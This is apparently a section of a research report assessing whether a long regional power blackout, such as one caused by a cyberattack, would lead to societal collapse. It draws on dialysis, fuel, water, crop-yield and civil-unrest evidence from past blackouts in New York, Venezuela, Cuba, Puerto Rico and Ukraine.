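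Farm animals are in more immediate danger than people. A shed with several thousand pigs or chickens needs fans, and the animals often die within hours if the fans stop. German rules require backup generators on such farms, but the fuel usually lasts a day. Farmers can milk a small herd by hand but not a large one, and unmilked cows may develop an udder infection and die. Dairy Australia advises farmers to plan for an outage lasting days and to resume milking at least once a day by the third day.

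Hunger takes much longer than thirst to kill, and a healthy adult can live for weeks on very little food. Empty shelves on day four would cause fear and misery and endanger babies and people who are already ill, but most of the population would have some weeks in which help could arrive. Stamber and colleagues classed losing the ability to feed people as a problem of weeks to months, and concluded that food would then have to come from areas that still had power.

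Germany's federal government also stores grain and other staples, which it can release for processing and hand out through public kitchens run by the army, the Red Cross and the government's technical relief agency. Petermann and colleagues thought that distribution would still be very unsatisfactory, because communication between warehouses, shops and officials would break down. They suggested preparing one disaster-proof shop for every 10,000 inhabitants, or about 8,000 nationwide, which would cost little compared with the loss it is meant to prevent.

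### Hospitals and clinics

Hospitals do better than most buildings at first because they have generators, but four of New York City's 75 hospitals were without power at some point during the 2003 blackout.

During a blackout, hospitals have to take in patients who normally get care elsewhere. Doctors' offices and pharmacies close, nursing homes have to evacuate, and people whose breathing machines have stopped come to the emergency department for electricity. Hospitals also keep small stocks of drugs and supplies to save money, so they depend on frequent deliveries. Petermann and colleagues expected shortages of insulin, blood and dialysis fluid to develop during the first week. They thought that by the end of that week, local and regional staff would no longer be able to cope without supplies and trained people from outside.

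Power cuts can quickly disrupt dialysis. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, only 28 percent of the dialysis centres in one survey had a generator on site. Most of the outages lasted less than a day, but an estimated 44 percent of patients missed at least one treatment, compared with 5 to 9 percent normally. Beth Israel, a hospital in Manhattan, went from no dialysis outpatients to about 45 within 48 hours.

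The number of dialysis patients gives a rough upper limit on this danger. The United States had about 399,000 at the end of 2009, so a region of 100 million people would have had about 130,000. Most could not live much longer than a week or two without treatment, so most would die if a blackout lasted three weeks, no clinic in the region reopened and nobody moved them out. That would be several times the 40,000 deaths in the previous section's worst one-week projection. The straight-line estimates could therefore be badly wrong for a long outage, even if everyone else had enough to eat and drink.

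Those assumptions are extreme, because planners know dialysis patients need help quickly and can move them by bus or aircraft to a city with power. Even 130,000 deaths would be about one person in 770. Deaths among patients whose care depends on electricity could make a long blackout one of the deadliest disasters in American history without bringing the region close to collapse.

### The loop between fuel, telephones and repair crews

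Planners worry most that the services needed to end the emergency also depend on electricity. Generators at hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges need fuel, and companies need power and telephones to deliver it. Crews restoring the grid also need fuel for their trucks and telephones to coordinate their work. If fuel deliveries and telephone service both fail, the blackout lasts longer and the generators need even more fuel.

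Fuel can get stuck at several points on its way to a generator:

- Many refineries generate their own electricity, but some produce more than they use and have to send the rest to the grid, so they cannot run when the grid is down. After Hurricane Sandy, an undamaged refinery in New Jersey with its own power plant could be useless because of a problem at a nearby substation.
- At the terminals where tanker trucks fill up, electronic equipment measures and blends the fuel. Without it, loading may stop completely, and drivers might be breaking the law if they carried fuel with the wrong mix.
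- Most filling stations have no generator. Some US states require stations to bring one in within 24 hours, but legislators had hurricanes in mind, which give days of warning.

Telephone networks can fail at the same time. A typical American exchange has fuel for two or three days, although some of the largest sites can run for a week or more. Many exchanges also use city water to cool their equipment, so they can overheat if the water supply fails, even with full fuel tanks. Grid companies sometimes rent lines from telephone companies to control distant substations. When those lines fail, engineers have to send someone to the site.

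Emergency services have their own radios, but these may not last longer in a blackout. In 2010 Germany was replacing an emergency radio network that had four to eight hours of backup power with a digital one whose base stations had batteries for only two. Petermann and colleagues expected the army to take a few days to arrive and help, by which time the digital network would have failed. Germany may have improved the batteries since then.

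Partial fuel deliveries can keep an exchange running much longer. If an exchange has three days of fuel in its tank and trucks replace a fraction *f* of what it burns each day, the tank lasts 3/(1 − *f*) days. That is three days with no deliveries, six if trucks replace half the fuel, and 30 if they replace 90 percent. If deliveries keep up with consumption, the tank never runs dry. Planners can therefore stop the loop without restoring normal fuel supplies if they get enough fuel to a limited number of places and strictly prioritize who gets it.

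The loop also depends on repair crews, nurses and truck drivers, who live in the same dark, cold or overheated homes as everyone else, some with children to look after. Stamber and colleagues thought that many residents would leave if they could, and that some would not come back, as happened in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Their departure would reduce the number of people who need food and water, but it would also take away some of the workers who could restore supplies.

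### What breaks the loop

German law requires large oil reserves, which Petermann and colleagues thought could meet the need even in a long blackout. Most of the petrol and diesel is in tanks above ground, so workers can fill trucks and railway tank cars by gravity, without pumps. The difficulty is finding enough trucks, deciding who gets the fuel, and telling everyone while the telephones are down. In the United States, the government could remove a legal obstacle by suspending the rules on fuel blends, but the loading equipment would still be broken.

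After Hurricane Katrina, the Colonial Pipeline company brought in 2,000-kilowatt portable generators to run the pumping stations on its large fuel pipeline without grid power. The work was expensive and complicated, but Stamber and colleagues concluded from it that big pipelines probably would not be the main bottleneck in a long outage if companies had prepared. A blackout affecting 100 million people would require many more of these generators at once, so the example suggests that the method can work, but not that enough generators would be available.

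Grid operators can also reconnect the most important customers first. This is especially useful for protecting water supplies, because pumping water takes little electricity. America's public drinking water systems use about 1 percent of the country's electricity, and its public sewage plants use about 0.8 percent. At those rates, water and sewage services for 100 million people need an average of about 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of three gas plants like the one that helped to restart Portugal. Water supply is also concentrated, with about 8 percent of the country's public systems serving 82 percent of the population. That works out at some 3,600 systems in a region of 100 million people.

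In practice, operators would need more power than that, because a pumping station often shares its line with thousands of homes. They would also need accurate lists of critical customers, which Texas lacked in 2021. But a region that had recovered even a tenth of its normal supply would have several times as much electricity as its water systems use. Most people would go without piped water for weeks only if the grid stayed almost completely dead for that long, or if local lines were too badly damaged to carry the available power.

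Outside help also needs little working infrastructure. An airport can handle relief flights with an intact runway, a few hand-held radios and someone with binoculars, and aircraft can carry enough fuel to leave without refuelling there. Diesel locomotives can bring in food and fuel, although crews may have to set track switches by hand and clear stranded electric trains. Soldiers can set up kitchens and field hospitals, but Petermann and colleagues expected the German army's medical help to bring only local relief.

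The help available to each person in a blackout depends on how many people still have power for each person who doesn't. When Puerto Rico lost power, there were about 100 mainland Americans for every resident. If a blackout hit 100 million Americans, there would be just over two people outside it for each person inside. Help per person could be about 40 times scarcer, although it could arrive by road, unlike in Puerto Rico. This is the strongest argument that a regional blackout would be worse than anything on record, and evidence from smaller disasters cannot refute it.

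Coordination could fail as well. In 2010 Germany had 5,200 water suppliers and about 3,000 telecommunications companies, and the rules for managing a disaster in health care alone were spread over at least 11 laws and ten sets of regulations. Officials would have to coordinate all of this without telephones, and Petermann and colleagues expected the coordination to be extremely deficient.

They went further, writing that it would be "nearly impossible to prevent a collapse of all of society". Few official studies use the word "collapse". But elsewhere they described the outcome as a national catastrophe, in which the government could no longer supply everyone with what they needed and outside help could only soften the effects. They did not study the months after the power returns, so they had no evidence that the region's society would be unable to recover. They also thought the probability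 of such a long blackout might be minimal.

The scenario is a good guide to what happens when power stays off almost everywhere for two weeks, but a poorer one when operators restore some supply within days and send it to hospitals and pumps. Engineers in Ukraine did this, rationing electricity for years under bombardment.

### What stays broken when the power returns

Societal collapse requires a lasting loss, so damage that persists after a blackout matters more than conditions on its worst day. Some of that damage is physical. During the 2003 blackout, steel plants lost about four days of production, and an explosion and fire at a plant in Lorain, Ohio, contributed to its owner's bankruptcy. More than half of Ohio's manufacturers had to stop work, for 36 hours on average, at a direct cost of about $1.08 billion.

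Natural gas service takes longer to restore when more customers have lost it, so some homes could still be without heat after their power returned. Dead livestock would take months or years to replace. People who had found jobs elsewhere might stay there.

A long blackout could also slow repairs to the grid itself if it shut down the plants that make the special steel large transformers need. As of 2007, only 11 companies in the world made this steel. Two of them were American, with plants across the eastern United States. If attackers destroyed transformers in the east and caused a long blackout there, they might also stop these plants when utilities most needed their steel. Foreign suppliers could replace some of the lost steel, but not quickly.

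All of this would be costly, and some towns might never recover. But the survivors could eat and drink once the pumps and trucks were running again, so these losses look more like a deep regional depression than a collapse. That assessment could change if the outage lasted long enough to ruin a harvest.

### A worldwide loss of electricity and the harvest

Modern farming depends on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and pumped water. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to crops if the whole world permanently lost its electrical infrastructure. They studied corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57 percent of the calories people eat.

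They began with maps that divide the world's farmland into small squares and record how much each square produces. Other maps showed how much nitrogen and pesticide farmers used there, how much of the land they irrigated, whether they used machines, and what the climate and soil were like. The researchers then fitted an equation for each crop:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is one of those factors, and each β measures how strongly that factor affects the yield. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects of the factors multiply. If losing either of two factors would cut the yield by 30 percent, losing both would leave 49 percent of it (0.7 × 0.7). The researchers fitted the equations on 80 percent of the data and tested them on the rest.

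They then changed the inputs to match a world without industry. In the first year, farmers still have about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, left over from earlier production. They also have enough diesel, because the world keeps about 147 million tonnes in storage above ground, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Electric irrigation pumps stop at once. From the second year there is no artificial fertiliser, pesticide or fuel, and farmers rely on cattle to pull ploughs and provide manure.

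| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37 percent | 48 percent |
| Corn | 30 percent | 48 percent |
| Rice | 32 percent | 35 percent |
| Soybeans | 15 percent | 42 percent |

Crop yields fall most where farming is most industrialized. In North America they fall by an average of about 30 percent in the first year and almost 48 percent after that, and parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent. Africa loses less, about 26 percent, because many of its farmers already use few of these inputs.

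The true losses would probably be larger, because the researchers had no suitable data on seeds, farmers' skills or the health of draft animals, and most of what they left out would reduce harvests further. Many farmers, for instance, buy new corn seed every year from companies that would no longer be able to produce it. An earlier estimate based on harvests before industrialisation put the fall at 60 percent. Some of the model's results are also odd, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage. For example, the model predicts that rice farmers would harvest over 10 percent more without pesticides, which probably reflects problems with the data.

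A bigger problem is that the model by Moersdorf and colleagues has little bearing on a regional cyberattack, because it assumes that most of the world's grids fail and stay down for more than a year. They list globally coordinated cyberattacks as one of four possible causes of such a failure, along with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, solar storms and an extreme pandemic. If one region lost power for a few weeks, farmers there might lose some animals and part of a planting or harvesting season, but factories elsewhere would still be making fertiliser and diesel.

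A regional blackout could still cause hunger abroad. The United States is one of a few countries central to the food trade, and if its exports stopped, other governments might ban their own exports out of fear. World food reserves last only four to seven months. A blackout would probably have to stop American farms or ports for a season to have this effect, far longer than any outage that hackers or accidents have caused.

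### The claim that 90 percent of Americans would die

The claim that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year without power comes from arguments about electromagnetic pulse, not hacking. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a huge area. Moersdorf and colleagues write that one such explosion could affect the entire contiguous United States and that manufacturers now need 12 to 24 months to produce a large transformer.

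The scenario therefore combines a national blackout, physical damage everywhere at once, and repairs that take a year or more. The same number would apply to a cyberattack only if the attack caused all three. No known cyberattack has physically damaged transmission equipment.

A 90 percent death toll is hard to defend even for an electromagnetic pulse. It would mean about 300 million deaths, leaving some 33 million Americans alive. In 1900, when very few homes had electricity, the United States had 76 million people. The comparison is a little unfair, because Americans then had horses, hand pumps, wood stoves and millions of experienced farmers, but it shows that the land can feed far more than a tenth of today's population without a grid.

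Estimates by Moersdorf and colleagues support the same conclusion. North American harvests would fall by nearly a third in the first year and by nearly half after that, but a large part of the corn and soybean crop now goes to animals. If people ate those crops themselves, even half a harvest would provide much of the food they need. The researchers assume that some transport still works.

A year-long national blackout might kill many millions of people, but for it to kill 90 percent of the population, nearly every attempt to adapt would have to fail. The strongest argument for the 90 percent figure is that food in Iowa is no use to people in New York if nothing can move it, which makes the claim depend on transport and water instead of harvests. Trucks and trains would have to stay idle for months while the country still had large stocks of fuel, and almost everyone would have to be unable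 to reach drinkable water or walk to where there was food.

A regional blackout would be much less severe. If hackers cut off power to 100 million Americans, about 230 million others would still have electricity and working farms, refineries and trucks. Some people could also leave for places with power, and unlike Puerto Ricans, they wouldn't have to cross the sea.

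## Whether long blackouts break down social order

Link 6 is the claim that losses of water, food and medical care worsen each other until society collapses. Repair crews and truck drivers can stop that process only if they can travel safely, so it matters how people behave when the power stays off. Many people expect riots. When Johansmeyer, who works in reinsurance (insurance for insurance companies), pointed to past blackouts that had done only limited harm, people kept asking him, "What about riots?"

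### Johansmeyer's argument

His answer has four premises:

1. Cyberattacks on power grids have caused only small outages, which engineers reversed quickly.
2. Much larger blackouts with other causes have not led to major unrest.
3. Unrest is rare after disasters of any kind.
4. When unrest does follow a disaster, it grows out of grievances that people already had.

Johansmeyer concludes that a hostile state is very unlikely to cause riots by hacking a grid, because too many things would have to go wrong one after another.

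The attacks in Ukraine and Poland support the premise about small outages, but that premise has little to do with link 6, which starts from the assumption that a long regional blackout has already happened. The other three premises matter more here.

Johansmeyer's best evidence on large blackouts comes from the United States. A 2003 blackout left 50 million people without power in the summer heat, and there was very little looting. New Yorkers held parties on their front steps, and restaurants sold off perishable food cheaply. Conditions were worse after Hurricane Ida, which cut power to more than a million households in Louisiana in August 2021. Nearly half of them were still without power a week later. People were short of food and water in extreme heat, hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients, and another major hurricane had hit the state a year earlier. More than 80 people died, but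 there was no civil unrest.

Johansmeyer names eight large American blackouts, in 1965, 1977 and 2003 and after Hurricanes Sandy, Florence, Laura, Ida and Ian. Serious unrest followed only the 1977 blackout. One case in eight is compatible with a true rate of unrest anywhere from under 1 percent to about 50 percent, so the American record alone is not enough to show that unrest is very unlikely.

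Johansmeyer counts 22 cases of disaster-related unrest worldwide since 1970. Two earlier studies by other researchers counted 176 and 225. He thinks such studies often overstate how common unrest is, but accepts that his own list may be incomplete. Unrest is rare by any of these counts, because there have been thousands of disasters since 1970, but most of them did not cut off a city's food and water for days. The share of long urban blackouts that led to unrest would be a more useful figure, but there have been too few of these blackouts to calculate it with any confidence.

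According to research on political violence, people are more likely to riot when they have little left to lose, or when a disaster has left the state too weak to stop them. The risk seems highest in countries between dictatorship and democracy, because dictatorships tend to suppress unrest and democracies give people other ways to complain. The best predictor of unrest after a disaster is whether there was already unrest.

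Johansmeyer admits that this predictor is of limited use for forecasting. It is also not very reassuring about a blackout affecting 100 million people, because a region that large would contain many places with serious grievances. Only two American riots since 1949 have cost insurers more than $1 billion, adjusted for inflation, and one was in 2020.

### New York in 1965, 1977 and 2003

The New York blackout of 1977 is the usual counter-example. It lasted 25 hours and affected 9 million people, and by one estimate up to 80 percent of the economic damage came from unrest. Unrest accounted for an even larger share of insured losses, $28 million compared with $2 million from the blackout itself, according to Insurance Journal (2003). This is partly because insurance policies seldom cover losses from a power cut.

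New York stayed calm during the blackouts of 1965 and 2003. Darkness alone cannot explain the disorder in 1977, because the 1965 blackout also began in the evening. Heat alone cannot explain it either, because the 2003 blackout came in August. Size and duration do not explain the difference, since the 2003 blackout lasted slightly longer than the 1977 one and affected more than five times as many people.

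Johansmeyer attributes the 1977 riots to intense grievances that existed before the blackout. New York had nearly gone bankrupt two years earlier, and unemployment was high. The explanation is plausible, but three blackouts are too few to show whether grievances alone caused the riots or combined with other factors, such as the heat that night.

The riots during New York's 1977 blackout did not lead to societal collapse, and the city was functioning again within days. But the disorder began as soon as the power failed, long before anyone was hungry, so planners cannot assume that people will stay calm until supplies run out.

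### Panic and looting in disasters

Sociologists who study disasters have long argued that mass panic and looting are largely myths. In 2006, Kathleen Tierney and two colleagues examined media coverage of Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before. Johansmeyer cites their finding that reports of looting and violence were largely exaggerated.

The belief that looting is widespread can do harm even where it is false. Truck drivers who believe a city is full of armed looters may refuse to go there, and officials who believe it may send soldiers to guard shops instead of delivering water. A long blackout would make this worse, because people without phones or television would struggle to check rumours.

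The research is most reassuring about the first days of a disaster. In most disasters that sociologists have studied, outside help arrived before people ran out of supplies at home. It is less clear how neighbours would treat each other in the third week without deliveries.

### Venezuela in March 2019

The worst blackout in Venezuela's history began on the evening of 7 March 2019. Viscidi and Graham (2019) note in *Blackouts in Venezuela* that power rationing was already routine. Hyperinflation had already left millions of people short of food and medicine before the water pumps stopped.

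Maracaibo, Venezuela's second-largest city, was peaceful for more than two days. Caracas Chronicles' *The Sack of Maracaibo* (2019) describes people playing dominoes on the morning of Sunday 10 March and cooking their meat together before it rotted. Some grocers gave away food. But food and water were running out, and looting began that afternoon.

Looters hit about 500 businesses over the next few days, from bakeries to a cigarette factory. In one shopping centre they looted 105 of the 270 stores, according to Euronews' *Shopping centre looted amid Venezuela blackout* (2019). The country's main business organisation put the losses at $50 million, according to Caracas Chronicles' *In Maracaibo, the Local Government Takes the Side of the Looters* (2019).

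The police and army did little to stop the looting. A local business leader said that they stood aside or watched, and the human-rights group Codhez reported in *Chaos in Maracaibo* that some police and soldiers had joined in. The mayor, however, said that security forces had dispersed the criminals.

The looting also made the food shortage worse. The country's largest private food supplier lost vehicles and large quantities of food and drink, and business leaders warned that the damage would make it harder to supply the region, according to Fox Business' *Venezuelan city devastated by looting during power outages* (2019). Many of the small shops that were looted had been giving food to hungry people. This is the loop in link 6, on the scale of one city.

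The loop did not last long. Power returned to many parts of the country on 12 March, and on the 13th there were no reports of further unrest in Maracaibo, where people queued outside the shops that were still open. Looters also hit supermarkets in Caracas, but no other city suffered damage like Maracaibo's. Rights groups linked four deaths and at least 300 arrests across the country to protests and looting (Valderrama, 2019, *Four dead, hundreds detained after Venezuela blackout*). The health watchdog Codevida attributed 15 deaths among dialysis patients to the blackout (Michigan Public, 2019), so if both counts are right, the loss of medical care killed more people than the disorder did.

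The riot in Maracaibo, Venezuela, during the 2019 blackout looks comparable to New York's in 1977, although Johansmeyer wrote in 2025 that he knew of no such riot after a blackout since then. New York's insured losses of $28 million would be about $120 million at 2019 prices, compared with $50 million in Maracaibo, a smaller and much poorer city. Johansmeyer could fairly reply that Venezuela had the sort of grievances he considers necessary for such riots.

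He has more difficulty explaining when the looting in Maracaibo began. He argues that a blackout's duration does not appear to be decisive, because cities stayed calm in 2003 and through longer outages after Hurricane Sandy. But Maracaibo's grievances were years old and the looting started only on the fourth day, which suggests that duration matters a great deal once food and water run short. Outside help had little time to affect the outcome, since the power began to return within five days.

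### Cuba since 2024

Cuba is a test of how well a society endures repeated blackouts. Its power grid has collapsed repeatedly since October 2024 because of fuel shortages and ageing equipment, and the crisis deepened after the United States tightened oil restrictions in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026). The collapse on 18 September 2026 was at least the sixth of the year according to CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026), and the eighth according to Morales's *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026* (2026).

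Even on ordinary days, power cuts in Cuba were lasting 12 to 20 hours by the spring, according to the Red Cross federation's *Cuba* (IFRC, 2026). In May, parts of Havana had no power for 20 to 22 hours a day. On 26 October the national utility expected to meet less than 36 percent of peak demand, according to *Electricity Supply in Cuba to Cover Less Than 36% of Peak Demand This Monday* (Rojas, 2026).

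About 87 percent of Cuba's water-pumping systems depend on the national grid, and the IFRC found that people in many areas had gone between 5 and 42 days without piped water. Nearly a million people rely on tanker trucks, which are also short of fuel. By April, hospitals had a backlog of more than 96,000 operations because they were saving electricity for cancer patients and emergencies.

Reuters' *Inside one Havana apartment building as Cuba went dark* (2026) describes life in the building during a nationwide blackout in July. A resident whose tap had been dry for a week said neighbours still helped one another, but only up to a point: "Everyone can share a small bucket of water." During the same blackout, dozens of people gathered in the street to watch a World Cup match on a television powered by a generator.

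Protests in Cuba have become much more common. Cubalex counted 229 in March 2026, the most in any month since July 2021 (CiberCuba, *Cubalex*, 2026). In most protests, people have banged pots and blocked roads. On 13 May, hundreds of people protested in several parts of Havana, the largest night of protest since the energy crisis took hold in January. *Protests flare across Havana as power cuts deepen amid US blockade* (Sherwood, 2026) described the protests that night as mostly peaceful. *Cuba* (Taha, 2026) reported that a peaceful rally in the city of Morón in March ended with protesters ransacking a Communist Party office and burning its furniture in the street.

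elTOQUE's *Latest News on the Protests in Cuba* (2026) reported that in July, residents of one Havana neighbourhood stopped electricity workers from taking away its transformers. In a longer or more complete blackout, disputes like this could slow repairs by keeping engineers from moving scarce equipment to where it would help the most people.

Public order has held in Cuba, partly because the government punishes dissent severely. Courts sentenced some of the 2021 protesters to 20 years or more in prison. Cuba's relative calm is therefore weaker evidence that order would hold in freer countries, though people in those countries can also pursue grievances through elections and courts.

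Cuba's other losses look more lasting. Food production fell by more than half between 2021 and 2025, and emigration has cut the population by an estimated 14 to 18 percent. Infant mortality rose from 5.0 to 9.9 deaths per 1,000 births between 2019 and 2025. These trends began before the oil blockade, and the blackouts are only one of their causes. The IFRC warned in June of a significant risk that essential health and water services would break down. If Cuba did collapse, it would probably be through years of accumulating damage rather than the sudden breakdown that most versions of the claim describe.

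Cuba has had little outside support. It received one major shipment of Russian crude oil between January and mid-September. In April the UN had raised $26.2 million for a plan to help about 2 million people, or about $13 per person, and still needed $68 million, according to UN News' *Cuba energy crisis* (2026). Some families also had help from relatives abroad. One couple in the Havana building ran a fan for their baby with a portable power station that a grandmother had sent from the United States.

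### Puerto Rico and Ukraine

Puerto Rico had a longer total loss of power than either Venezuela or Cuba. In the months after Hurricane Maria in 2017, the average household went 84 days without electricity, and about 3,000 people died, but public order did not break down. The anger came out in July 2019, when large protests forced the governor to resign over leaked messages, some of which joked about the hurricane's dead. Puerto Rico had far more outside support than Cuba has had, and many people could leave for the mainland.

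Ukraine is the only case in which an enemy has kept attacking the grid itself. The state has continued to function through several winters of rationed power, while foreign governments supplied equipment and money and neighbouring countries took in millions of refugees.

Ukrainians also knew who was causing their blackouts, which probably helped to unite them. A cyberattack might not have this effect, because if nobody could quickly prove who was responsible, many people would blame whoever they already distrusted. After Venezuela's 2019 blackout, the president blamed sabotage backed by the United States, and his critics blamed his government's incompetence.

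### How near these cases come to the scenario

GovAI's scenario, a week without power for 100 million people, comes to 16.8 billion person-hours. The next table compares it with the cases above for which a rough total is possible. The Venezuela total assumes that 25 million people had no power for five days, which is probably too high because some areas got power back sooner. The Cuba total assumes an average of six hours a day without power from February to October 2026, which is probably too low.

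| Case | People without power | Time without power | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | 9 million | 25 hours | 0.2 billion |
| Venezuela, 2019 | 25 million | Five days | 3 billion |
| Puerto Rico, September to December 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 6.7 billion |
| Cuba, February to October 2026 | 10 million | Six hours a day | 16 billion |
| GovAI's scenario | 100 million | One week | 16.8 billion |

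Cuba has probably lost as many person-hours of power in 2026 as people would lose in GovAI's scenario. But most Cubans have had a few hours of electricity on most days, enough to run some pumps and charge phones. People in a total blackout would not have that, so the comparison offers only limited reassurance.

Venezuela is the closest match for how such a blackout would begin, since the whole country lost power without warning. The blackout in GovAI's scenario would last about four days longer than it took for looting to start in Maracaibo, and would cover a region with four times as many people. But most rich countries would start with fuller shops, a more stable currency and a more trusted police force than Venezuela had in 2019.

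Louisiana after Hurricane Ida is the best evidence of how people in a rich country would behave after a week without power, but the whole state had only 4.7 million people. No rich country has had tens of millions of people lose power for a week at once, so nobody knows whether people would stay as calm in a blackout that large.

### Objections to Johansmeyer's argument

Johansmeyer treats unrest as a sign that a blackout has been extremely severe. One objection is that people can die in large numbers without rioting, as they did in Puerto Rico, so an absence of riots is weak evidence that people have enough to eat and drink.

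Johansmeyer would probably reply that he set out to examine one common fear and says plainly that there are other reasons to protect the grid. That is a fair defence, but it means his article cannot settle link 6. The objection also applies to people who treat riots as evidence of collapse. New York recovered from its riots, and Maracaibo was quiet the day after its looting ended. Disorder matters for collapse only if it stops relief and repairs for long enough to make the shortages permanent, which did not happen in either city.

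A more serious problem for his argument is that it relies on outside help. He writes that after a disaster "unaffected regions mobilize aid, and recovery begins swiftly." Louisiana could draw on the rest of the United States, but a blackout affecting 100 million Americans would leave far fewer helpers for each person in need.

Johansmeyer argues that anyone who predicts an outage far worse than any on record needs strong evidence. This is a good reason to doubt that such a blackout will happen, but it does not answer the objection, because link 6 is about what would follow if it did. Cuba is more useful evidence because it has kept functioning for most of a year on very little aid. However, it had some electricity throughout, and many of its people had already left.

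Another objection is that human attackers, unlike storms, can deliberately return to break what engineers have repaired, or hit water systems and fuel supplies at the same time as the grid. None of the American blackouts that Johansmeyer discusses involved anything like this. Ukraine has faced such attacks, and Cuba has faced a different kind of deliberate pressure, with a foreign government keeping fuel scarce for months. Both societies have held together.

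Johansmeyer would point out that Russia used missiles to cause Ukraine's long blackouts after its hackers had achieved much less, and that damage from hacking is usually easier to reverse. But Ukraine and Cuba show only what societies can bear when they lose power in stages and have time to adapt. An attacker who hit electricity, water and fuel together on the first day would give people much less time to adapt.

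The last objection is that nearly all of this evidence predates AI that is good at hacking. Johansmeyer would probably answer that better security has kept cyberattacks small for two decades and can keep improving, though that is uncertain. AI could affect whether a blackout happens and how long it lasts, but it does not change how long people can go without water or whether they share what they have.

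AI could affect how people behave in a blackout if someone used it to flood a frightened region with convincing false reports, for example that the water is poisoned or that a relief depot has closed. Such a campaign would work best in the first hours, while people still had charged phones and a signal, and at the edges of the blackout, where drivers and volunteers were deciding whether to go in.
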